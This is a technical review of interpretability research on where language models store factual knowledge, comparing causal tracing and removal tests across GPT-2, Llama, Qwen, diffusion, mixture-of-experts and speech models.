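Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two-site cases as logic gates. Distributed storage behaves like an AND gate, and redundant storage like an OR gate. Causal tracing is a restoration test, so redundancy should produce several peaks, while distribution should produce weak effects or none.

In a removal test, a researcher who damages one of several copies of a fact sees no change and may conclude that the copy doesn't matter. Causal tracing avoids this problem because it starts with every copy corrupted.

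The last row of the table combines the two kinds of storage. No single site is sufficient or necessary for the answer, so the restoration and removal tests both show no effect, even though the three sites together produce the answer. A site may therefore still matter when neither restoring it nor removing it has an effect.

Real models don't switch from no answer to a full answer at a fixed threshold, so tracing a distributed fact might show effects spread across many components when measured in logits, but a flat result when measured in probability.

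Several peaks in a trace don't prove that the model has several copies of the fact. Suppose that, in the trace for Windows Media Player, attention copies the link to Microsoft from "Windows" to "Player". Restoring the state at either token could then recover the answer, even though "Player" only got the information from "Windows". To show that there are two copies, a researcher would have to restore the state at one token while blocking its route through the other.

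### Spread across layers and spread across tokens

A fact can be spread over several layers at one token or over several tokens. A trace of hidden states can usually detect the first arrangement but may miss the second.

Suppose the MLPs in layers 13 to 17 each add a fifth of the signal for a fact at the last subject token. Restoring any one MLP's output supplies only a fifth of the signal, so a trace of single MLP outputs is flat. But the hidden state after layer 17 contains all five contributions, so restoring it supplies the full signal, and the trace of hidden states has a clear peak.

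In GPT-2 XL, restoring a single MLP output has almost no effect, but restoring a hidden state at the last subject token has a strong one. So if tracing hidden states finds no localised effect, the fact being spread over many layers at one token is a poor explanation.

Now suppose "Windows" and "Player" each supply half a unit, and the last token of the prompt reads both directly. The halves first combine at that last token, so no state within the name contains a full unit and the trace shows only the late site. If attention instead combines the halves at "Player", the hidden state there contains the full unit from that layer onwards, and the early site reappears. Distribution therefore removes the early site from the trace only if the model keeps the pieces at separate tokens until it has finished processing the name.

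Language models can spread information over tokens in this way. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studies in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. Simple classifiers could identify the task from the model's internal states with 100% accuracy, but copying the states at one position into another prompt never transferred the task. Transfer required copying the states at nearly all the positions. Adding noise at any single example position did not hurt performance either, so neither test found an effect at a single position, as in the three-site case above.

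The paper contrasts this with factual knowledge, which it describes as editable at a single MLP layer, so it gives no direct evidence that facts are spread across tokens. But it shows how a model could use information that tests of single positions would miss.

Timing can cause a similar problem at one token. Later tokens may read from the subject's last token at layer 10 and again at layer 20. Restoring that token's state at layer 20 leaves the earlier reading corrupted. Restoring it at layer 10 could repair both readings, but only if the model has identified the subject by then. A fact that needs both readings could therefore have a weak trace even though all the information passes through one token.

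### How facts build up at the subject

Much of the evidence that facts are spread over layers comes from removal tests. Geva, Bastings and colleagues used these tests in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to follow information from the subject to the answer. They tested each model on prompts it answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

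They first blocked the last token's attention to other parts of the prompt, a test that Saynova and colleagues later used on recalled facts and guesses. In the middle and upper layers, blocking its attention to the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at lower layers. Information about what is being asked therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

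Geva and colleagues then examined what information the subject's last token holds when the prompt's last token attends to it. They converted the hidden state into a ranking of words and counted how many of the top 50, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half did. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The input vectors of the subject's tokens held much less of this information, so the model's layers must have added most of it.

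To find out which layers add information about the subject, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the early MLP layers cut the share of related words at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. They conclude that factual associations are spread across the early MLP layers.

The result fits that conclusion, but it doesn't show that any one fact is spread across several layers. If each fact depended on a single layer, with different facts in different layers, removing ten layers at once would still destroy most of the information about most subjects. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing layers separately for individual facts.

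Their study also suggests that part of a fact can lie outside the MLP layers. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer at the last token produced an output whose top-ranked word was the model's answer. In 30.2% of these extraction events, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

A causal trace can have one clear peak even when the model needs weights in both MLP layers and attention heads to recall the fact. Causal tracing corrupts the input but leaves the weights unchanged, so when a researcher restores the subject's hidden state, the attention heads can read it as usual and contribute whatever their own weights supply.

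In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used several kinds of patching and simple classifiers to locate the lookup in early MLP layers at the end of the athlete's name. After those layers, a classifier could read the sport from the hidden state. But the researchers could not explain how individual neurons carried out the lookup, which appeared to involve many neurons across several layers.

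Their failure to find an explanation is consistent with distributed storage, but they may just not have found the right way to describe the neurons. It also has little bearing on flat traces, because all the computation happened at one token, and restoring the hidden state there could still produce a clear peak.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), removed connections between components instead of whole layers. They set each connection in GPT-2 medium to zero and kept it if this made the correct answer sufficiently less likely. For each kind of knowledge, this left a circuit with less than a tenth of the model's connections. The circuit for countries and their capitals had 451 connections.

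They then ran each circuit on its own. On prompts like those used to build them, the circuits placed the correct answer among their top ten predictions 73% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the whole model. The circuits for capitals and official languages did as well as the whole model, but the one for the countries of landmarks succeeded only 60% of the time.

The circuits for GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large included attention heads and MLP layers throughout much of the network. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models accumulate knowledge gradually. But each circuit covers many facts with the same relation. Some of its connections may be needed for only a few of those facts, and others may process grammar or identify what information is requested.

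### How many layers does one fact need?

Results averaged over facts or relations can't show how many layers an individual fact needs. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured this directly in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly.

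One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The procedure for it had three steps:

1. They looked for the earliest layer at which the model had done enough work on the name. To test a layer, they copied its hidden states at the name into all later layers. If the model still answered "German", it needed no further processing at those tokens. For this prompt, the earliest such layer was layer 9.
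2. They tried to skip layers before that point. They passed Merkel's hidden state directly from one layer to a later one and filled the skipped layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. Jumping from the input to layer 5 failed, because the model gave Gates's language, but jumping to layer 4 worked.
3. They repeated the search from layer 4, always making the longest jump that preserved the answer. The next jump was to layer 8.

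Hochman and colleagues call the remaining layers a minimal path. Their method tests both the effect of removing the skipped layers and whether the remaining layers are enough. They later repeated the search without requiring the path to end at the earliest possible layer, to see whether the model could reach the answer another way.

| Average or share of facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
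| Last layer needed at the subject | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Steps in the main path, counting the input | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Last layer needed in the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Hochman and colleagues found that most facts needed several layers, and that most had a second path that was longer and ended deeper in the network. They conclude that fact storage in models is both distributed and redundant.

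There is strong evidence that the processing takes several steps, but it's less clear that each step retrieves part of the fact. Llama's main paths are short and start at the bottom of the network, and two-thirds of them skip no layers. Models such as Llama also combine the pieces of split words in their first few layers, so some of the steps may be necessary only because the model has to identify Angela Merkel before it can look up her language.

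Hochman and colleagues inserted hidden states from each path into another prompt and checked whether the model could write out the subject's full name. It could do so for only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. They infer that recall often doesn't depend on an explicit step of identifying the subject. But a state could identify the subject well enough for later layers to use without enabling the model to write out the name in a new prompt, so some of the steps may still be assembling the name.

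Other tests by Hochman and colleagues are more relevant to flat traces. They copied the subject's state at the end of the main path into all later layers and left another subject's states in the earlier layers. Llama then lost the correct answer for 44.5% of facts and Qwen for 56%, so in roughly half of the cases the final state at the subject was not enough by itself. They attribute this to information that the model needs from the earlier states on the path.

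Some of these failures may instead occur because a state from one depth does not work well at another. When the researchers copied the same final state into every layer, including the early ones, the answer was still wrong for 37% of facts in Llama and 63% in Qwen. The other subject's states also support a competing answer, whereas the noise used in ordinary causal tracing does not.

A separate test identified layers at which later tokens had to read the subject. In 50.1% of Llama's main paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information to later tokens as well as transform the subject's own state. In about 15% of all paths, the first layer already had to do this. For such facts, restoring one state at the end of the path would come too late to repair everything the later tokens had read. This could weaken a causal trace, but Hochman and colleagues didn't run causal traces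 on the same facts, so we don't know by how much.

The alternative paths are less likely to hide a peak, because they all process the subject at the same tokens and several of them can use a clean state restored early in the network. They may therefore widen a peak or move it to a different layer without removing it.

It's also uncertain how independent the alternatives are. Hochman and colleagues count a path as an alternative if it differs from the main path in any way, so two paths may share layers. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative still gave the correct answer. This suggests that different layers can do similar work, which isn't quite the same as the model having two complete copies of a fact.

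The position of an alternative path also depended on what Hochman and colleagues put in the skipped layers. When they used the most recent state from the path instead of the other subject's states, the average endpoint in Llama moved from layer 13.93 to layer 17.73, but the number of steps hardly changed. They suggest that the conflicting information from the other subject had forced the model to compute the answer earlier.

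They also acknowledge that they don't know whether models use the alternative paths in a normal run. The paths could be leftovers from training that become useful only after an intervention.

### Several routes to the same answer

After retrieving a fact, the model has to read it out of the subject's hidden state, and it may do this in several ways at once. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines this stage, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. It uses a small set of handwritten prompts for which the correct answer is among the model's top ten predictions.

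They mostly used direct logit attribution rather than restoring or removing states. This method applies the model's final output step to one component's output to see which tokens it makes more or less likely. It measures what the component contributes directly to the prediction, but misses any influence it has through later components.

For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

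- **Subject heads** read from "The Colosseum" and raise the logits of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** read from "is in the country of" and raise the logits of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain".
- **Mixed heads** read from both parts of the prompt and combine the two effects.
- **MLP layers** at the last token raise the logits of many countries, regardless of the subject.

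The model picks the right answer, "Italy", because both parts of the prompt raise its logit. Suppose, for example, that the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has a total of 4 and the other two have 2 each, so the combined output singles out "Italy" even though neither kind of head does so alone.

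Chughtai and colleagues also found that subject heads can produce irrelevant facts. One still promoted "basketball" when the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan is from. The other routes help outweigh such mistakes.

Causal tracing should still find an early site here, even though the answer's dependence on several contributions makes the fact look distributed. Tracing leaves the relation's words intact, so the relation heads and the MLP layers still promote countries in the corrupted run. In the invented example, "Italy" and "Spain" would each have a logit of 2 in that run, and restoring the subject's state would raise "Italy" back to 4.

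Several subject heads can also read from the same hidden state. Restoring one head's output might have little effect, while restoring the state repairs the input to all of them. A trace of individual heads would then be diffuse, even though a trace of hidden states would have a clear peak.

Mixed heads could be more of a problem. Chughtai and colleagues found that information about the subject also moves to the words of the relation, where mixed heads pick it up. If it moves there before the layer a researcher restores, that part of the information stays corrupted. The fact is then spread across tokens, and restoring the last subject token can recover only some of it. Chughtai and colleagues didn't measure this transfer rigorously, so their study shows that the route exists but not how much it weakens a trace.

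They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia. The analysis by Hochman and colleagues adds some causal support, since the processing of later words in Llama and Qwen also depended on information taken from the subject at intermediate layers.

### Compensation after damage

A redundant component may contribute little in a normal run but take over when another component fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

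In one study, researchers ran removal tests on factual prompts from CounterFact. They replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output from other prompts, using 15 replacements to average out the variation between them. Before and after each replacement, they measured how much every layer contributed directly to the model's original answer.

In one example, when the output of attention layer 18 was replaced, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLP layers that normally reduced the answer's logit reduced it less after the replacement, which also partly offset the damage.

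Removal tests are misleading because other layers can compensate for the layer removed. McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer had contributed directly. Without compensation, we would expect the logit to fall by more than that contribution, because later layers also lose the removed layer's output. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in these results at about 70%. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 10 units to a logit would lower the logit by only about 3.

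In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later tested whether this happens more generally by removing individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a single task. They found compensation in every family, but it was incomplete on average and varied a lot between prompts. The later components sometimes overcorrected.

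Compensation can reverse the apparent importance of components. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where other attention heads back up the main name-copying heads. Removing the main heads had an effect of 0.14, while removing the backups had an effect of 0.74. The researchers then repeated the removals while holding other downstream components at their clean values to prevent them from compensating. The effect was now 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

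These are removal tests. A causal trace should still show a peak for the main component when there is a backup of this kind, because restoring the main component's output still brings the answer back. The trace should miss the backup, which contributes little in the clean run while the main component is working. The backup's saved output therefore contains little of the answer, and restoring it in the corrupted run has little effect.

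McGrath and colleagues replaced outputs at the last token, so their results concern how the model reads out an answer near the late site. They don't show that other subject tokens compensate when the last subject token is damaged. The closest evidence for redundancy at the subject comes from Hochman and colleagues, who found alternative paths, but it's uncertain whether those paths operate in normal runs.

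### "Degenerate" knowledge neurons

In 2023, Chen and colleagues reported that multilingual versions of BERT and GPT contain groups of redundant neurons, which they called degenerate knowledge neurons. In biology, "degenerate" describes different structures that can perform the same function. Suppressing some of the neurons in a group left the model's answer almost unchanged, but suppressing the whole group made the correct answer much less likely.

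This fits redundant storage, but a removal test can't show that each neuron holds a full copy. In the three-site example, removing one site also leaves the answer intact, although no site could produce it alone. A large group of neurons could behave the same way if each supplied a little evidence and the total was more than the model needed. To show that there are separate copies, researchers would need to restore one part of the group in a corrupted run and get the answer back.

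The relevant neurons can change with the wording of the prompt, so a group that looks redundant may contain neurons that the model uses for different queries. Even if the neurons do hold copies of the fact, the trace need not be flat, because neurons at the same token all write to the same hidden state, and restoring that state restores their contributions together.

### Causes that single interventions miss

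Philosophers have long discussed effects that have more than one sufficient cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their distinctions to experiments on neural networks. Its main example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it.

If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks may hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. Under the usual counterfactual test, a throw caused the bottle to break only if the bottle would have survived without that throw. Neither throw passes, because the other rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock instead arrives first and prevents Billy's from having any effect, they call it preemption. Backup heads resemble Billy's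 rock in the preemption case, because they become important only once the main heads stop working.

Mueller argues that the same problem affects neural networks even though their effects are a matter of degree. Suppose two neurons can each raise a later component's output by 0.9, but that output can't go above 1. With both active, the output is 1. Removing either neuron lowers it to 0.9, so each seems to account for only 10% of the effect. If both are off and the output is 0, restoring either one raises it to 0.9, so each seems to account for 90%.

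A removal test would therefore make both neurons look unimportant, while a restoration test would detect both. Mueller recommends intervening in both directions for this reason, and so do Heimersheim and Nanda. Overdetermination is a good explanation for weak effects in removal tests but a poor one for a flat causal trace.

Mueller is cautious about how often overdetermination occurs. When he wrote in 2024, researchers had found backup heads in language models, but no clear case of components that were simultaneously active and fully redundant. He expected the contributions of several components to add up in most cases, so that each would still have a measurable effect. Hochman and colleagues have since found alternative sufficient paths for most facts they tested, but this doesn't establish how common overdetermination is, because the paths may not be active at the same time.

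Mueller also expected that, in cases of preemption, a simple removal test would find the main cause and miss the backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backups had the larger effect in GPT-2 small. When a backup compensates well enough, removing the main component barely changes the output, so a removal test can miss the main cause too.

Distribution is harder to deal with. If two pieces of a fact are useless alone, we have to restore them together. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured such interactions in GPT-2 small by changing two components at once:

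interaction = effect of changing both − sum of the effects of changing each alone

If components acted independently, their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects would be zero. For pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers, this difference was often positive or negative. These experiments concerned gender bias, not factual recall, and they copied altered states into intact runs, so they were removal tests. They show that effects measured one at a time can't always be added to get the joint effect, but they don't show that facts with flat traces depend on pairs of components.

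Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 336 hidden states for the Space Needle prompt make 56,280 pairs and about 6.3 million groups of three. Yan and colleagues avoid an exhaustive search by partly replacing each component and gradually adjusting the amounts until only a small set remains. On a gender-bias dataset in GPT-2 medium, this was 229 times faster than adding components one by one and gave similar results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a related search over groups of attention heads, but none of their five tasks was factual recall.

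Even a thorough search can miss the relevant combination. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) looked for a local mechanism to explain why a model's skills can interfere with one another, and found none. It stresses that an unsuccessful search "rules out only the tested interventions" and doesn't establish a distributed mechanism. The same applies to a flat causal trace. To show that a fact is distributed, a researcher has to find a group of states that recovers the answer when they are restored together, but not when each is restored alone.

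### How training data can change where a fact is encoded

Models with the same design may encode facts in different places if their training data presents those facts differently. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023) by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly what each model had read about each person.

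When each person had only one biography, the models could memorise it but usually couldn't answer questions about people left out of the question-answering training. When the training data contained several versions of each biography, with different wordings and sentence orders, the models could answer most of these questions.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the models' hidden states. For models trained on varied biographies, the classifiers could identify a person's attributes from the state at the end of the name. Without that variation, the information was mostly missing there and became readable only later in the biography, often just before the model had to state the fact.

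A plausible reason is that a fixed text lets the model predict what comes next from more than the name. If a biography always mentions a birth date and then a birthplace, the model can use the name and the date together to predict the place. Changing the order removes this shortcut, so linking every fact directly to the name becomes more useful.

Information spread across several tokens is one of the more promising explanations for missing early sites in facts that a model has memorised. If a real fact appears in the training data mostly as part of one repeated passage, the model may need several words from that passage to recall it. Restoring only the last subject token might then not be enough.

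The experiment doesn't confirm this prediction for causal tracing, because Allen-Zhu and Li used classifiers to find out what hidden states contained but didn't restore or remove those states to see whether the models used them. They also used artificial biographies and small models. A direct test would train two models on the same facts, one with varied wording and one with fixed wording, and compare their traces on prompts that both models can complete.

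## Do some kinds of model give weaker or more diffuse traces than others?

A model's training data and design may both affect where it encodes a fact. If a type of model tends to give weak traces, we can learn little about a particular fact from a weak trace in one of those models.

The standard picture comes mostly from GPT-2 XL and similar models, which process text from left to right. Researchers have since traced newer models of that kind, as well as masked diffusion models, mixture-of-experts models and a model that takes speech as input. These studies compare averages, so they don't show how many individual facts lack an early site.

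### Differences between model families

Choe and colleagues made the broadest comparison, tracing 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. For each model, they used 100 CounterFact facts that it answered correctly and concentrated on the last subject token.

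In the restoration test, early MLP layers had the largest effects in most GPT and Llama models, while in Qwen models early attention layers had large effects too. Choe and colleagues conclude that attention contributes more than the MLP layers in Qwen, but their results for the whole family are less one-sided, and both kinds of layer contribute. Early attention layers also had a strong effect in GPT-2 Large. Each DeepSeek model resembled the model it started from.

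The second test, which they call severing, repeats the frozen-MLP experiment for attention and MLP outputs in turn, in the layers where each had its most concentrated effects. The table shows how far the indirect effect fell:

| Model | Fall with attention severed | Fall with MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

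By this test, Qwen looks almost the same as Llama, and it depends on attention less than GPT-2 XL does.

In the third test, Choe and colleagues removed the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token by setting them to zero, five layers at a time. They then measured what share of the model's top 50 output tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing early MLP outputs greatly reduced this share in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, and removing early attention outputs did so in the small Qwen and DeepSeek models. This test also had exceptions, as Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that started from Qwen gave inconsistent results.

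Two of the three tests point to early attention in Qwen, but the severing test doesn't. Choe and colleagues trust the removal test more than this one, because information can take other routes around a severed attention layer.

But the three results may not conflict. In the severing test, the rest of the subject is still noisy, so attention at the last subject token has little clean information to collect, and severing it has little effect. Anything that attention collected earlier in the clean run is already in the restored state. In the removal test, taking away early attention may prevent the model from putting the name together, leaving the MLP layers with nothing to look up. On this reading, attention helps identify the subject in Qwen, and the MLP layers still retrieve the facts.

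This can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen pattern persisted with one-token names, which have no separate tokens to combine. But attention at a token can also draw on that token itself, so restoring attention's output might bring back the identity of even a one-token subject.

Choe and colleagues looked for a design feature that would explain the difference, but it wasn't predicted by the size of the MLP layers, the number of attention heads, the type of attention or the size of the vocabulary. For example, Llama and Qwen use the same type of attention but gave different results. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from several design choices interacting with training.

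Another study gives some reason to doubt that Qwen is very different. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* includes a trace of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which the main early site was in the MLP layers, with a secondary contribution from early attention. This is close to what Choe and colleagues found for the Qwen family as a whole.

In either case, the early site is at the usual token. Model family therefore seems to matter most when a researcher restores only MLP outputs, since part of the effect in Qwen may lie in attention. Model family is a poor explanation for a hidden-state trace that is flat at every subject token.

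### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model trains on texts with a random share of the tokens hidden and learns to fill them in. To generate text, it starts with a row of mask tokens and replaces them over several steps.

With bidirectional attention, every token can attend to every other token, so the hidden state at "The" in "The Space Needle" can represent the whole name. The states within the name can even depend on later words in the prompt that specify what is being asked.

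*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares two diffusion models with left-to-right models of the same size and depth. It pairs LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B. The second pair is more closely matched because Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights. The researchers added the usual Gaussian noise to the subject, placed eight mask tokens after the prompt, and measured the answer's probability at the first of them.

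The early site appeared at the last subject token in all four models, mainly in the MLP layers. It was much weaker in the diffusion models. This may be because they were less confident than the models they were paired with, and low-confidence answers tend to have weaker traces. On clean runs, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.54 in LLaDA and 0.71 in Llama 3. Within each of the four models, the third of facts with the most confident answers also had the highest peak.

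The researchers therefore grouped the facts by clean-run probability and compared the models within each group. They left out facts below 0.1, where the normalised indirect effect becomes unreliable. The table shows the peak recovery at the last subject token:

| Clean-run probability | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 45% | 18% | 65% | 28% |
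| 0.3 to 0.4 | 71% | 16% | 76% | 34% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 59% | 23% | 74% | 45% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 68% | 20% | 74% | 46% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 66% | 38% | 85% | 49% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model has the lower peak in all 18 comparisons. LLaDA's peak is between 18% and 57% of Llama 3's, and Dream's is between 41% and 72% of Qwen2.5's. Individual figures are rough because some groups are small (the smallest has 32 facts), but confidence clearly doesn't explain the whole gap.

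The matching is limited because each model's group includes only the facts it answered correctly, so the groups contain facts of similar probability but not the same facts. One model may give an answer 60% probability because it recalled the fact, while another may reach the same probability from a cue. A stricter comparison would use only facts that both models in a pair answer correctly and with similar confidence.

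*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* concludes that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. The low peaks show that restoring the last subject token is less effective in these models, but not where the rest of the information is. It may be at the subject's other tokens. There is a precedent in mT5, where the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last.

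Three further pairs of models gave broadly similar results, except for DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model that started from GPT-2 Medium. Its effect was strongest at the first subject token, so checking only the last subject token would underestimate it.

### Masking the subject instead of adding noise

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* also traces LLaDA and Dream, but finds much stronger effects at the subject. In LLaDA, restoring the subject's hidden states at a single layer recovered roughly 70% to 90% of the lost probability across most of the network. The effect stayed at the subject until around layers 25 to 28, then moved to the mask token where the answer appears.

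The study masks the subject, which is less likely to disrupt a diffusion model's normal processing than adding noise. It also appears to restore all the subject's tokens together, whereas the peaks in the table above are for the last subject token only.

The researchers then restored groups of attention and MLP outputs at the subject in LLaDA:

| Outputs restored | Share of lost probability recovered |
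|---|---|
| First-layer attention | 24% |
| MLP layers 1 to 8 | 78% |
| First-layer attention and MLP layers 1 to 8 | 94% |
| All of layers 0 to 8 | 94% |

No single MLP layer recovered more than about 3%, although the early layers together recovered nearly everything. Tracing one MLP output at a time would therefore give a flat result, as it does in GPT-2 XL.

The researchers tested what first-layer attention contributes by restoring it while limiting which words the subject's tokens could attend to. It kept 84% of its effect when those tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, and 21% when they could attend only to the subject's own tokens. They conclude that attention first adds information about the question's wording to the subject's hidden states, and early MLP layers then use the combination to look up the fact.

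The attention experiment is the best evidence for the first part of this account. The table is weaker evidence that the lookup depends on that part. The separate effects of attention and the MLP layers add up to 102%, slightly more than their joint effect, so restoring them together gives no benefit beyond the sum of their separate effects. The saved MLP outputs also come from a clean run, so they already reflect the effect of first-layer attention.

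The trace of LLaDA had a second peak at the subject, in layers 18 to 25. This peak seems to show the retrieved information on its way to the answer, not another copy of the fact. To test this, the researchers restored one group of layers while blocking the other by holding it at its corrupted values. Restoring the early layers recovered 95% normally but only 2% with the later layers blocked. Restoring the later layers worked equally well whether or not the early layers were blocked. A trace of 432 facts in Dream had the same general pattern, including a strong effect of early attention.

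Both diffusion studies place the lookup in early MLP layers at the subject, but they differ on how much a restored state recovers and on the role of attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a secondary attention effect in Dream and attributes it to Dream being derived from Qwen2.5. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* finds an important attention effect in LLaDA as well, even though LLaDA isn't derived from Qwen.

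The stronger recovery in the second study could come from corrupting with masks, from restoring more tokens, or from both. If restoring more tokens is the main reason, diffusion models hold the fact at several tokens of the name, and their low peaks do not mean recall is spread across the whole network. An experiment that restored only the last subject token, and then the whole name, under each kind of corruption would separate these explanations.

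The role of attention also affects how to interpret traces of reworded prompts. In a diffusion model, rewording a prompt could move or weaken the early site by changing what the subject's states contain.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer chooses which of several small MLPs, called experts, process a token. An effect within a layer may therefore be concentrated in one expert or spread across several. If it is spread out, restoring the whole layer's output may bring back the answer even if restoring any single expert's output does not.

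Lu and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. They had already chosen a layer for its strong effect at the prompt's last token. In that layer, they replaced one expert's contribution in the corrupted run with its contribution from the clean run, leaving the router's choices unchanged. As with the layer, they chose the expert on one set of 128 facts and measured its effect on another.

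In Qwen3, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51% of the average recovery from restoring the whole layer. It increased the logit difference by 0.44 more than the layer's other active experts did on average. Inserting its contribution from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the benefit depended on the particular fact. But this expert was the most effective one in only 53 of the 115 facts for which experts could be ranked, so the effect was concentrated but did not depend on a single expert.

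In Mixtral, by contrast, restoring the selected expert raised the logit difference by only 0.10, compared with 0.46 for the whole layer, and did worse than restoring the other active expert. Restoring the two experts from the clean run together raised it by 0.30 more than restoring random pairs. A trace of Mixtral's individual experts could therefore look weak even when the trace of its layers has a clear peak.

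The noise can also change which experts the router chooses. For 70 of the 128 Mixtral facts, the corrupted run used at least one expert that the clean run had not. Restoring one expert from the clean run doesn't remove the contribution of an expert that only the corrupted run used. This source of weak effects doesn't exist in models with a single MLP per layer.

These results concern the late site, so they don't show whether mixture-of-experts models have a weaker early site. Lu and colleagues also didn't trace a model with ordinary MLP layers for comparison, and Qwen3 and Mixtral differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast between them to the number of experts.

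### Speech input

Speech provides the clearest case of a weak average trace without an obvious difference in storage. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) traced SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 trained further on speech and text. SpiritLM converts audio into speech tokens and processes them with the same layers it uses for text.

The researchers turned the factual prompts from the 2022 study into synthetic speech. They kept the prompts that SpiritLM answered correctly or nearly correctly, selecting separately for text and speech. Their published averages cover 754 prompts. To corrupt a spoken subject, they aligned the audio with its transcript and added noise to the speech tokens that covered the name.

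With text input, SpiritLM's traces were almost identical to those of Llama 2, including the early site. The effects were much smaller and more diffuse with speech input, although some remained around the subject in both MLP and attention layers. Modica and colleagues present the effects as heat maps on a logarithmic scale and give no numerical estimate of the difference.

Diffuse storage is unlikely to explain the weak speech traces, because text prompts produce the usual early site in the same model. The model may instead have difficulty turning speech into the subject representation that its MLP layers respond to. Modica and colleagues favour a similar explanation, a mismatch between the model's internal representations of speech and text, but they haven't confirmed it.

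The measurement could also be responsible. A spoken name usually takes up many short tokens, so restoring one token repairs only a small part of the name. Alignment errors could leave part of the name free of noise. The averages are also not normalised, so they would shrink if SpiritLM were less confident with speech or if the noise did less damage.

The recordings may have contributed to the difference. A speech-recognition program got about 19% of the words wrong when transcribing them, and the researchers note that proper nouns are hard to transcribe. Selecting facts that SpiritLM answered correctly should have removed many unclear recordings, but probably not all. Comparing the same facts, matched by clean-run probability as in the diffusion study, would help show how much of the difference is real.

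### How far the results reach

All these traces come from open models, whose weights researchers can download. Causal tracing requires reading and overwriting hidden states, which companies generally don't let outsiders do with closed models. A company could run the same experiments on its own closed model, but outside researchers couldn't check them.

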